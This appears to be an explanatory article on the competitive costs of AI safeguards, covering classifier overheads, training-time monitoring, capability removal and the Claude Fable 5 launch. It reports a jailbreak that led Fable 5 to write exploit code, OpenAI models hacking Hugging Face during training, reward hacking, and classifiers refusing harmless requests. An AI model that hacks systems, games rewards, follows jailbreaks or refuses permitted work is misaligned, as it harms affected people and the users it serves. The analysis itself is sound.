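# Adoption drag: how safety costs affect competition between AI developers and product teams

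## What are safety costs, and when do they put a firm at a disadvantage?

A safety cost is anything a firm gives up to make a product safer, whether money, computing power, time, capability or customers. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers incur these costs when they test a model for dangerous abilities, hold back a release, train the model to refuse certain requests or turn a customer away. Carmakers and drug companies incur them too, largely because the law requires it. In AI, most risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

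Economists and AI researchers have long worried about the competitive effects of voluntary restraint, meaning safety measures, delays or refusals of business that no law requires. A firm that practises it bears a cost that its rivals can avoid. If customers then move to those rivals, careless firms grow at the expense of careful ones. How often this happens depends on the size of the cost, who ultimately pays it, and how customers judge the safer product.

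### From developer to product team to end user

A developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A product team is a firm or group that builds a product or service on a developer's model, such as a start-up with a chemistry tutoring app or a bank's software department. The end user is the person who types questions into the product, such as a pupil or a bank clerk.

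Suppose the developer behind the tutoring app adds a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier uses computing power on every request, which the developer pays for at first. The developer can pass this cost on to the product team by raising its prices, and the product team can pass it on to the pupil's parents by raising the app's subscription price. Other safety costs are not financial. If the classifier wrongly blocks a harmless question about chlorine (a false positive), the pupil gets no answer and the product team gets the complaint. The developer can reduce this problem with a fallback, which sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. The pupil then gets a worse answer and may not know why.

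Safety friction is the part of the safety cost that users and product teams feel directly, through refusals, delays, identity checks and reviews. Adoption drag, which is not an established term, is the slower uptake of a product that results from this friction. Product teams seldom choose a developer's safeguards and can only switch to another developer. One developer's decision can also affect products in many fields because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and elsewhere.

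### Five kinds of cost

Safety costs differ in what the firm gives up and in how the sacrifice grows as the business grows.

| Kind of cost | Examples | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Safety researchers' pay; a classifier on every request | Research is mostly a one-off cost; the classifier's bill rises with use |
| Delay | Extra weeks of testing before release | Returns with each new model |
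| Lost capability | Lower scores on some tasks after safety training | Rises with use, if the firm spends computing power to make up for it |
| Lost uses or customers | Refused contracts; users who leave over false positives | Rises with the number of people affected |
| Paperwork | Risk reports, audits, identity checks | Reports return with each model; identity checks rise with customer numbers |

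One-off safety costs hurt small firms most because they have fewer customers to spread the expense across. A one-off expense of $30,000 comes to $30 per customer for a firm with 1,000 customers, but three cents per customer for a firm with a million. Other costs grow with use. A classifier that costs $3 per customer adds the same amount per customer at both firms, so the total rises in proportion to sales. Firms are more likely to pass this kind of cost on in their prices.

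Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separating the expense of developing a safer model, the time it adds before release, and the performance it takes away. Leike judged development expense to be mostly independent of the model's size, but it can recur because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Leike proposed measuring lost performance in money, as the cost of the extra computing power the safer model needs each time it runs to match the quality of the less safe one. If the safer model always has to write two answers and keep the better, the cost is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the cost at 40%, which is right if the four are in addition to a failed first attempt. If the model writes only four answers in total on those tasks,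 the cost is 30%.

A safety method can do well on one measure and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts methods by date, cost and performance, and rates value learning (training an advanced system to have human values) as cheap and very good in performance but slow to get working. In a market with a strong first-mover advantage (the lasting market share a firm gains by releasing before its rivals), a few months can decide who wins. A firm in that market might be unable to use such a method, however little it cost.

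### The alignment tax

AI researchers usually call these costs the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost or lost performance of an AI system built to be safe, compared with one built without that concern. Alignment means that a system uses its abilities in line with what people intend and value. The term goes back to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes Christiano's description of it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Much of this cost is not monetary. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry in the online forum's reference pages, lists developers' time, computing power and lost performance.

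The same entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless, and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real systems should fall somewhere in between.

Christiano saw two ways to respond to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, which requires companies or governments willing to bear the extra cost or wait until a system is aligned. EA Forum's *alignment tax* adds that this can mean persuading individual actors or helping groups coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax through research, either by improving easily aligned algorithms until they perform as well as the rest, or by making existing algorithms easier to align. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes the latter approach. Its method adds synthetic data to a model's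 pretraining data and needs no new algorithm, and the paper reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is easy to implement and sacrifices little capability.

Researchers who measure the tax tend to define it more narrowly. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) it is a subtraction:

alignment tax = general test score before safety training − general test score after it

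A model whose score falls from 80 to 78 has a tax of two points. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead measures how much less useful a model is on harmless requests than a version without safety training. The comparison has to be made within each language, since a model may answer badly in Swahili because its Swahili is poor rather than because of safety training. Neither measure includes release delays or time spent on paperwork. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that the tax in that scheme covers technical work on alignment, and that coping with AI's wider effects will probably take extra work, some of it not technical.

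A safety cost can also be negative, when the safety work makes the product better. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to those of GPT-3, which lacked that training and was more than a hundred times larger. But that comparison left out content restrictions, and Leike allows that refusing legitimate requests may carry its own tax. Much of the disagreement over whether safety costs anything comes from using "safety" to mean both training a model to follow instructions and restricting its content. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes the idea that the lowest possible tax is zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together and does not justify assuming that one must reduce the other.

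### The claim that careful firms lose

Bengio and colleagues express a common worry when they write that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages relative to those that prioritise development speed". In their example, a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. They support this mostly with formal models of AI races and analyses of incentives, which can show that the mechanism is coherent but do not measure how many customers a careful developer has lost.

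If the mechanism is strong, it can produce a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety because its rivals may do so. A race to the top is also possible, in which one firm adopts a safety practice and its rivals follow.

A safety cost puts a firm at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't bear the same cost and customers can easily switch to them. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for AI developers, because product teams can easily move from one developer's model to another's. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with tighter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, both of which were more widely adopted. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation. Stable Diffusion was also open-weight, meaning that its trained parameters were published, so anyone could run it and remove its safeguards. Many people would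 have chosen it for that reason alone.

Safety costs put a firm at a disadvantage only if buyers also place little value on the safety or can't see it. A hospital may well pay more for a safer diagnostic tool if it can tell which one is safer, but often it can't. Developers keep much of what they know about their models to themselves, and public test scores can hide large differences. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), who trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a buyer comparing those scores would have missed the problem. But visible misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption by themselves.

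Finally, the harm that the safeguard prevents must fall mostly on people outside the transaction, so the firm has little reason to consider it. Economists call harms and benefits to outsiders externalities. For example, the victim of a faked intimate image is usually not a customer of the developer or the product team. Courts can make the firm pay for some of the harm, but it is hard to trace an injury to one design choice when developers, application builders, deployers and users all contributed to it.

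### A worked example

A hypothetical firm with 1,000 customers who each pay $100 a year and cost $60 to serve makes an annual profit of $40,000. If it adds a safeguard that raises the cost of serving each customer by 5%, to $63, and drives away 20 customers, its profit falls to 980 × $37, or $36,260.

Of the $3,740 that the firm has lost, $800 comes from the customers who left and $2,940 from the extra $3 cost for each of the 980 who stayed. If the 20 who left go to an identical rival without the safeguard, the rival's profit rises to $40,800. That is $4,540 more than the firm's profit, though the two firms started with equal profits.

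To recover, the firm needs the safeguard to attract 102 new customers, about a tenth of its original customer base, since each brings in $37. It could instead charge the remaining 980 customers $103.82, if they think the safeguard is worth the extra $3.82 and stay. Even if a price rise drives some customers away, it may be better than absorbing the cost. At $103, the firm does better than at $100 as long as it loses no more than 73 further customers.

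The same percentage changes in costs and customers hurt profit more when a firm's margin is small. A 5% rise in the cost of service and a 2% loss of customers cut this firm's profit by 9.35%. If each customer had cost $20 to serve, the same changes would have cut profit by about 3%, and at $90 they would have cut it by 46%. A safeguard that hardly affects the developer's profit can therefore badly hurt a product team that keeps only a small margin over what it pays the developer.

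The same calculation can include the harm the safeguard prevents. Suppose the safeguard eliminates a 1% annual chance of an accident that would do $500,000 of damage, so it prevents an expected $5,000 of harm a year. That is more than the $3,740 of lost profit, so society is better off with the safeguard. If the firm would have to compensate victims in full, the safeguard also leaves the firm $1,260 better off on average. If it would pay only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard saves it $500 and leaves it $3,240 worse off. The firm breaks even if it would pay for about three quarters of the damage.

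Now let every rival adopt the safeguard at the same cost.

| Case | Customers | Price | Cost to serve | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 | $100 | $60 | $40,000 |
| One firm adopts it alone | 980 | $100 | $63 | $36,260 |
| All adopt it, prices stay, nobody leaves | 1,000 | $100 | $63 | $37,000 |
| All adopt it, prices rise by $3, nobody leaves | 1,000 | $103 | $63 | $40,000 |
| All adopt it, prices rise by $3, 20 leave | 980 | $103 | $63 | $39,200 |

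When every firm pays for the safeguard and prices rise by the full $3, the firm's profit returns to $40,000 and customers bear the cost. If 20 people still give up the product, because of the price or because the safeguard blocks what they wanted it for, the firm loses $800 instead of $3,740. Most of that difference comes from the higher price. If prices stay at $100, each firm earns at most $37,000, so all of them have a reason to want the safeguard removed, even though none has fallen behind the others. Prices will stay down if customers have an alternative, such as a foreign developer outside the arrangement or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

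## How much do safeguards cost the companies that train AI models?

Models with tools and internet access can do damage during training, before any customer uses them. In August 2026, OpenAI had just extended its automated monitoring to many more training runs. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that month, estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored".

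Inference is the work a model does when it writes text or takes actions, and much of it happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and earns rewards for good attempts, and a separate calculation then adjusts its parameters. The 20% is a share of the computing power used for the attempts, and only in the activities that OpenAI monitors this way. These activities are all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. Since August 7, they have also included any other use of the more advanced Astra with tools. The total from which the 20% is calculated excludes parameter adjustments and pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text.

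Monitoring therefore adds a smaller percentage to training as a whole. If a reinforcement learning run spends 70% of its computing power on attempts and 30% on adjusting parameters, monitoring adds 14% to the run. If such runs use half of the developer's training budget, it adds 7% to the total. The reporter Emily Forlini described the overhead more loosely, as an average of 20% on "aspects of training" (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so it must exceed 20% for some runs.

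The percentage excludes other costs of the same programme. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also rebuilt the environments in which it trains and tests models. It said this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give an amount. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating one incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

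Security restrictions can also force a developer to use its hardware for other work. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The rise fully offset the fall only if the other models had started with about 3.4 times as many chips as the Astra-class models. To the extent that the rise offset the fall, OpenAI lost progress on its most advanced model but kept its expensive hardware in use.

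### Running a deployed model

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of the same safeguard, which show how quickly its overhead can fall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. They added 23.7% to the computing power needed to serve users, even though Anthropic had built them on a smaller model to reduce that overhead. They also caused 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chatbot, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

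Leike had thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, and this was more than twice that. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Leike co-authored, that the overhead and refusals made the system less viable to deploy. They built three successors and compared them with the older design.

| Design | Computing power (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
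|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving comes from not running a compute-heavy check on every conversation. In the third design, only about a tenth of the traffic reached the larger classifier, but the small one processed all of it and accounted for about 77% of the compute. The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model already produces as it generates text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), against 8 billion for a small separate classifier.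 The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's total overhead at roughly 1% if it were applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. That fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, so the same second-stage classifier probably adds a larger percentage there.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the new one. But in the table, the old design refuses only 0.073% of traffic, so the fall is about a third. Cunningham and colleagues had set that version's sensitivity so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Much of the drop from 0.38% may therefore come from a different setting or different traffic rather than the new design. The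 final design refuses slightly more than the two before it, but needs much less computation.

Suppose a developer spends $30 a year on computing power for each customer and makes $40 of profit on each. If it can't raise its prices, a safeguard with a 23.7% computing overhead costs it $7.11 per customer, or 18% of the profit. A safeguard with a 1% overhead costs 30 cents, so a competitor would save little on computing power by leaving it out.

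These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a developer that wants to block other uses will pay more than 1%. Monitoring that starts with a probe can also be expensive. OpenAI's system also begins with detectors that read the model's internal activity, but it costs 20%, probably because its later stages investigate long sequences of actions by AI agents, which takes more work than judging a conversation.

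### Removing a dangerous ability

Users can run an open-weight model without its classifiers, so the developer may try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model instead. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had found that hacking skill grew as a by-product of general training, through security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

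Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In its test, a model gets three attempts to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores on the same test of 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek. So the cuts moved Moonshot from ahead of DeepSeek to behind it on this test, but the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

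Moonshot could lose customers who want the missing skill. Some of these are defenders with a legitimate use for it, such as finding flaws in old code that rarely gets a security review. For most other buyers, the cuts matter only if they also weakened ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi was still competitive, but only the uncut version's score on the same test would show whether the cuts lowered its score by a point or two.

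The 9.5 points also depend on the choice of test. When the US standards agency NIST evaluated Kimi K3 on a different set of exploit tasks, the model did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 samples, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average. K3 passed a third of Moonshot's test, which requires the same result. On a hard enough test, both versions of K3.1 Pro would score zero, and the cuts would appear to cause no loss in capability.

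### Does safety training weaken reasoning?

Moonshot meant to reduce its model's hacking skill, but safety training can also damage abilities that a developer wants to keep. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the problem. By 2022, researchers had seen it in models trained with human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a later study by Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model.

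More recent work concerns reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained one such model, s1.1-32B, separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The responses in SafeChain include long reasoning about the question, while those in DirectRefusal all have the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The researchers measured reasoning by the average score on three mathematics and science tests, and safety by the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

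| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain halved the model's harmful answers and lowered its reasoning score by 7 points. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the score by 31 points. The model was then worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training, so a developer could not sell it as a reasoning model.

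The loss in performance varied widely between models. On the science test alone, a model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on that test and became no safer, with harmful answers at 29.5% before training and 30.5% after. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled its own reasoning.

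Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment is too narrow to establish that. They trained only on harmful questions and used a simplified version of what developers do. DeepSeek describes a final training stage for its R1 model that aims to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. SafeChain had also reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The 31-point loss is better evidence that crude safety training can badly damage a model than of how much performance a competent developer would lose.

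Several research groups have since tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes three approaches:

- R1-ACT uses training examples that prompt the model to draw on what it already knows about safety.
- RPSA freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, so that safety training can't change them.
- Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a better trade-off with shorter reasoning in the safety examples.

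The last finding is hard to reconcile with the damage DirectRefusal caused, unless that damage came from repeating one fixed text rather than from the text's length.

*SAVeR²* (November 2026) first teaches the model to consider safety as it reasons, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It aims to make the model safer without any loss of general ability. The 2025 survey had found that earlier remedies reduced that loss to a slight one.

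There is some reason to expect that well-designed safety training will only slightly reduce a model's capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some kinds of safety training change a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge and reasoning. Studies of selected models are consistent with this hypothesis, but they don't show that safety training never impairs reasoning.

### How long does testing take?

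The safety training that Huang and colleagues studied took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight high-end chips. A commercial model needs far more safety training, but most of the delay from safeguards is likely to come from testing the model and securing the systems around it.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the level at which the company's rules require it to slow development until it has suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company would expand testing and security before any release. According to Fortune (2026), the rollout began a few days before September 8. So the finding delayed the release by about four weeks at most, and by less if the model wasn't ready on August 7. OpenAI's two-week pause in some reinforcement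 learning began before the finding and may have added to the delay.

Published testing hours are a poor guide to how long testing delays a release. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break Anthropic's new classifiers, which is most of a year's work for one person but about nine days for 25 people working eight hours a day. The company also ran the classifiers on live traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system evaluates real conversations but doesn't act on the results. Customers can keep using the existing product during such a trial, so the company doesn't necessarily lose a month of sales.

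Judging by OpenAI's account, more testing now takes place before a model is finished. In August the company said that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. A delay at that stage may set a company back more than one just before release, because it also holds up whatever the researchers would have built on the result. It is also harder for outsiders to see, because the company has rarely announced a release date by then.

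### Why published figures can mislead

Developers decide which costs to disclose, and they have reasons to make some look large and others small. OpenAI presented its slowdown as evidence that it was "pacing model development", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries. A substantial cost supports the case for coordination. Anthropic wanted to show that its safeguard was practical, so it had reason to stress how little computation the safeguard now needed. The 40-fold reduction in computation reported in its abstract is relative to the most computationally demanding design in the table. Compared with the old classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Moonshot's figures are evidence of restraint, and also of the company's ability to train a model that solves 90.5% of a hard hacking test.

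Percentages of computing power also leave out the salaries of the people who develop a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, and the 1% figure doesn't include their pay. A small developer can avoid some of that expense by copying a published method, but would still have to train and test classifiers for its own model.

The way a safety tax is defined can hide the benefits of safeguards. *SAVeR²* counts a tax only when reasoning gets worse, so a model whose reasoning improves has a tax of zero rather than a negative one. If researchers applied that rule separately to two tests, a model that lost two points on one and gained two on the other would have an average tax of one point, even though its average score had not changed.

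Finally, some safety spending goes to things a developer would want anyway. Isolating training systems from the internet protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public. OpenAI's alignment work also targets reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. A coding model that fakes its results is a bad product even if it harms no one outside the company. If monitoring catches the problem early, the developer also saves the computing power it would have used on a flawed training run. OpenAI didn't subtract that saving from its 20% figure.

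## What do safeguards cost the teams that build products on those models?

A safeguard that adds 1% to a developer's computing bill can hurt a product team much more, because it may block requests the team's product depends on. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, shows how this happens and how a developer responds to customer complaints.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic thought the model's skills in hacking and biology could help people cause serious harm, so it gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations and put extra classifiers on Fable 5, the version for everyone else. When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The classifiers also looked for distillation,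 which is using a model's answers to train a competing one.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests they were meant to stop, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, instead describes the safeguards as firing on about 5% of queries, which under the same assumptions would affect 64% of sessions.

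Neither average is a good guide to biology, where Anthropic deliberately blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and beneficial work can look alike. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It chose not to wait, which gave programmers the model sooner but left biologists mostly using Opus 4.8.

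Product teams had to do extra work even to use the fallback. They usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company's own apps switched models automatically, while the API blocked the request and returned a reason unless the team had set up a fallback. The chemistry tutoring app from the first section would have left many of the pupil's questions unanswered until its programmers set one up.

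Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes other complications:

- The API returns a blocked request with the code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only this code could treat a refusal as a finished answer.
- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a customer's document can trigger a block even if the question is harmless.
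- Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. If the biology classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, the team still pays. If the cybersecurity classifier does so, it doesn't.

Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests only in the categories with the fewest false positives, and that it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

The day after Claude Fable 5 launched, Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many academic subjects. The few customers who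 ask such questions all day would have noticed the safeguards far more than the average user.

### The hidden safeguard

Another safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic, without notifying users, made the answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt. The company disclosed this in the original system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

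Researchers and developers were furious. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, calling the covert limits "secret sabotage". By June 10, a day after launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did.

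*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be more robust, which takes time to get right. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned users to expect more false positives.

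The hidden version was still worse for many product teams. If Fable 5 wrote a poor training script, the team couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer, so it would have had to doubt even the answers on the subject that Anthropic had left alone. thezvi argues that visibly switching models would be less disruptive, even if it happened ten times as often. That is plausible for teams whose work is close to the restricted subject. A team that makes accounting software would have lost almost nothing either way.

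Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker protections. But this safeguard also had a commercial use, because restricting help with frontier models hinders Anthropic's competitors, so it is hard to say how much of the cost to users was a safety cost.

### Suspension and return

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code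 showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the jailbreak minor. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so it burdened programmers who had nothing to do with security research.

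The suspension probably disrupted most product teams more than the false positives did. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, and a team that had to use Opus 4.8 for 5% of its sessions would take a year to lose as many Fable sessions. A stricter classifier at launch might have prevented the suspension, but users would then have had the extra false positives from the start.

### Narrower safeguards

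Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. On August 7 it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain biology for a class, which would have helped a tutoring app a lot. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the change would have helped a drug discovery company very little.

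Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards on September 1 with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model search for vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Requests to write exploits or to test a system by attacking it still went to Anthropic's Opus models.

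Scores in the same announcement give a rough estimate of the remaining loss in performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. The safeguards therefore seem to have lowered the score by about five points, even though Opus models attempted the tasks that the safeguards blocked. Some of the gap could be chance. But even with its safeguards, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, so a team choosing between those two would do better with Fable 5.1, at least on this test.

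Anthropic also loosened a rule on data. At launch, it had required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, to help detect attacks spread over many requests. That was a problem for product teams that had promised their clients not to let anyone store their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. In September, Anthropic announced a system, developed with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance and healthcare, that would keep the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without any retention.

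### How a low rate can stop a long task

An automated task may send hundreds or thousands of requests to a model with nobody watching. Suppose that a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, and that the blocks are independent of each other. The chance that a task of 1,000 requests runs into at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

| Requests in the task | Chance of interruption if 0.05% are wrongly blocked | Chance if 0.005% are wrongly blocked |
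|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

To keep the chance of a wrongful block below 1% over a task of 1,000 requests, the classifier could wrongly block no more than about one request in 100,000. An interruption matters less if the product can switch to a weaker model for the blocked step and continue the task. Without that fallback, a job that starts in the evening may stop at midnight and stay stopped until someone notices in the morning. Sending the same request again often won't help, because it still contains the text that triggered the classifier.

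Real blocks cluster in certain fields, so they aren't independent. Suppose the 0.05% of requests that get blocked all come from 1% of customers, who send 1% of all requests. The classifier then blocks 5% of those customers' requests, and more than 99% of their 100-request tasks hit at least one block. The other 99% of customers never see a block. Clustering makes interrupted tasks much rarer overall, but it can make the model almost unusable for a biology or security company. A company in such a field should therefore measure the block rate on its own requests before it builds on a model, whatever the developer's average is.

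### Have customers switched?

The best-known case of switching followed the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on its own computers.

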